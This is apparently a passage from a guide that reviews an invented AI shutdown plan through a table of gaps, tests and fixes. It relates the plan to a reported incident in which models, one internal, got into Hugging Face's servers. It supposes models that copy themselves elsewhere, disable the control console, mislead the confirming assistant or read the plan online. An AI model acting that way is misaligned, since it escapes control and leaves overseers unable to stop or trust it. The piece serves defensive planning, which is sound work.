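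3. The chief executive can then order the shutdown of all the company's models.
4. Engineers shut them down from the main control console, and an AI assistant confirms that they have stopped.
5. If a model has copied itself elsewhere, the company asks cloud providers to remove the copy.
6. The safety team keeps the plan up to date on the staff website.
7. Senior managers rehearse it once a year in a tabletop exercise.
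8. Service resumes when the chief executive considers it safe.

The plan mentions all seven conditions, so it would pass a checklist review, but a careful reviewer would find a gap in how it handles each one.

| Condition | Gap | Document that would close it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the event | Omits models in training, testing and internal use | A scope that includes every running model | Replay a real incident and see when the plan starts |
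| Option leaders will order | Offers only a total shutdown | A list of steps, beginning with one job, and what each would cost | Ask the chief executive what evidence would justify each step |
| Trigger | Staff must first agree that a model is "out of control" | A list of events that staff can observe | Mix old alerts with harmless ones and see which jobs staff stop |
| Authority | Depends on one person | Signed permission for five people on call | Phone them on a Sunday night |
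| Owner | A whole team, so nobody in particular | A named owner, and a deputy in another department | Have an outsider check each year that both posts are filled |
| Means | The models may disable the console or mislead the assistant, and no cloud provider has agreed to help | A design for a separate switch, and signed contracts | Stop a harmless job with the console off and confirm it from power readings |
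| Practice | Engineers never stop anything | A schedule of live drills, with someone assigned to fix each fault | Time a drill, then repeat it against testers who have read the plan |

Real documents have some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, and internal ones only in some cases, although OpenAI's newer monitoring rules cover more. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework gets a formal review at least once a year and that several senior executives can propose updates. A reviewer should ask which of those executives has a duty to propose them.

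The invented plan would not have started during the Hugging Face break-in, because it did not cover models meant only for internal use, and the model mainly responsible was one of these. Widening the plan's scope might not have been enough, because staff would still have had to agree that the model was out of control. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June even after finding the message board.

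If the company had set a trigger for any sealed model that reaches the internet, it could have acted in late May, about six weeks before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. A trigger that sensitive would also cause false alarms, so it is practical only if the first step is to stop a single job. The company therefore has to choose the trigger and the list of options together.

The company could rewrite the scope, name an owner and sign the permissions within a week. The separate switch and the cloud contracts might take months. Until both are ready, the reviewer could ask the company to staff every shift with an engineer who can disconnect the computers by hand.

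The plan has two more gaps that the seven conditions don't cover. It is on a staff website that the company's own models may be able to read, so the company should move the sensitive parts offline. The chief executive decides when to resume service but also answers to investors for every day of lost revenue, so the plan should include written restart conditions and assign someone else to apply them.
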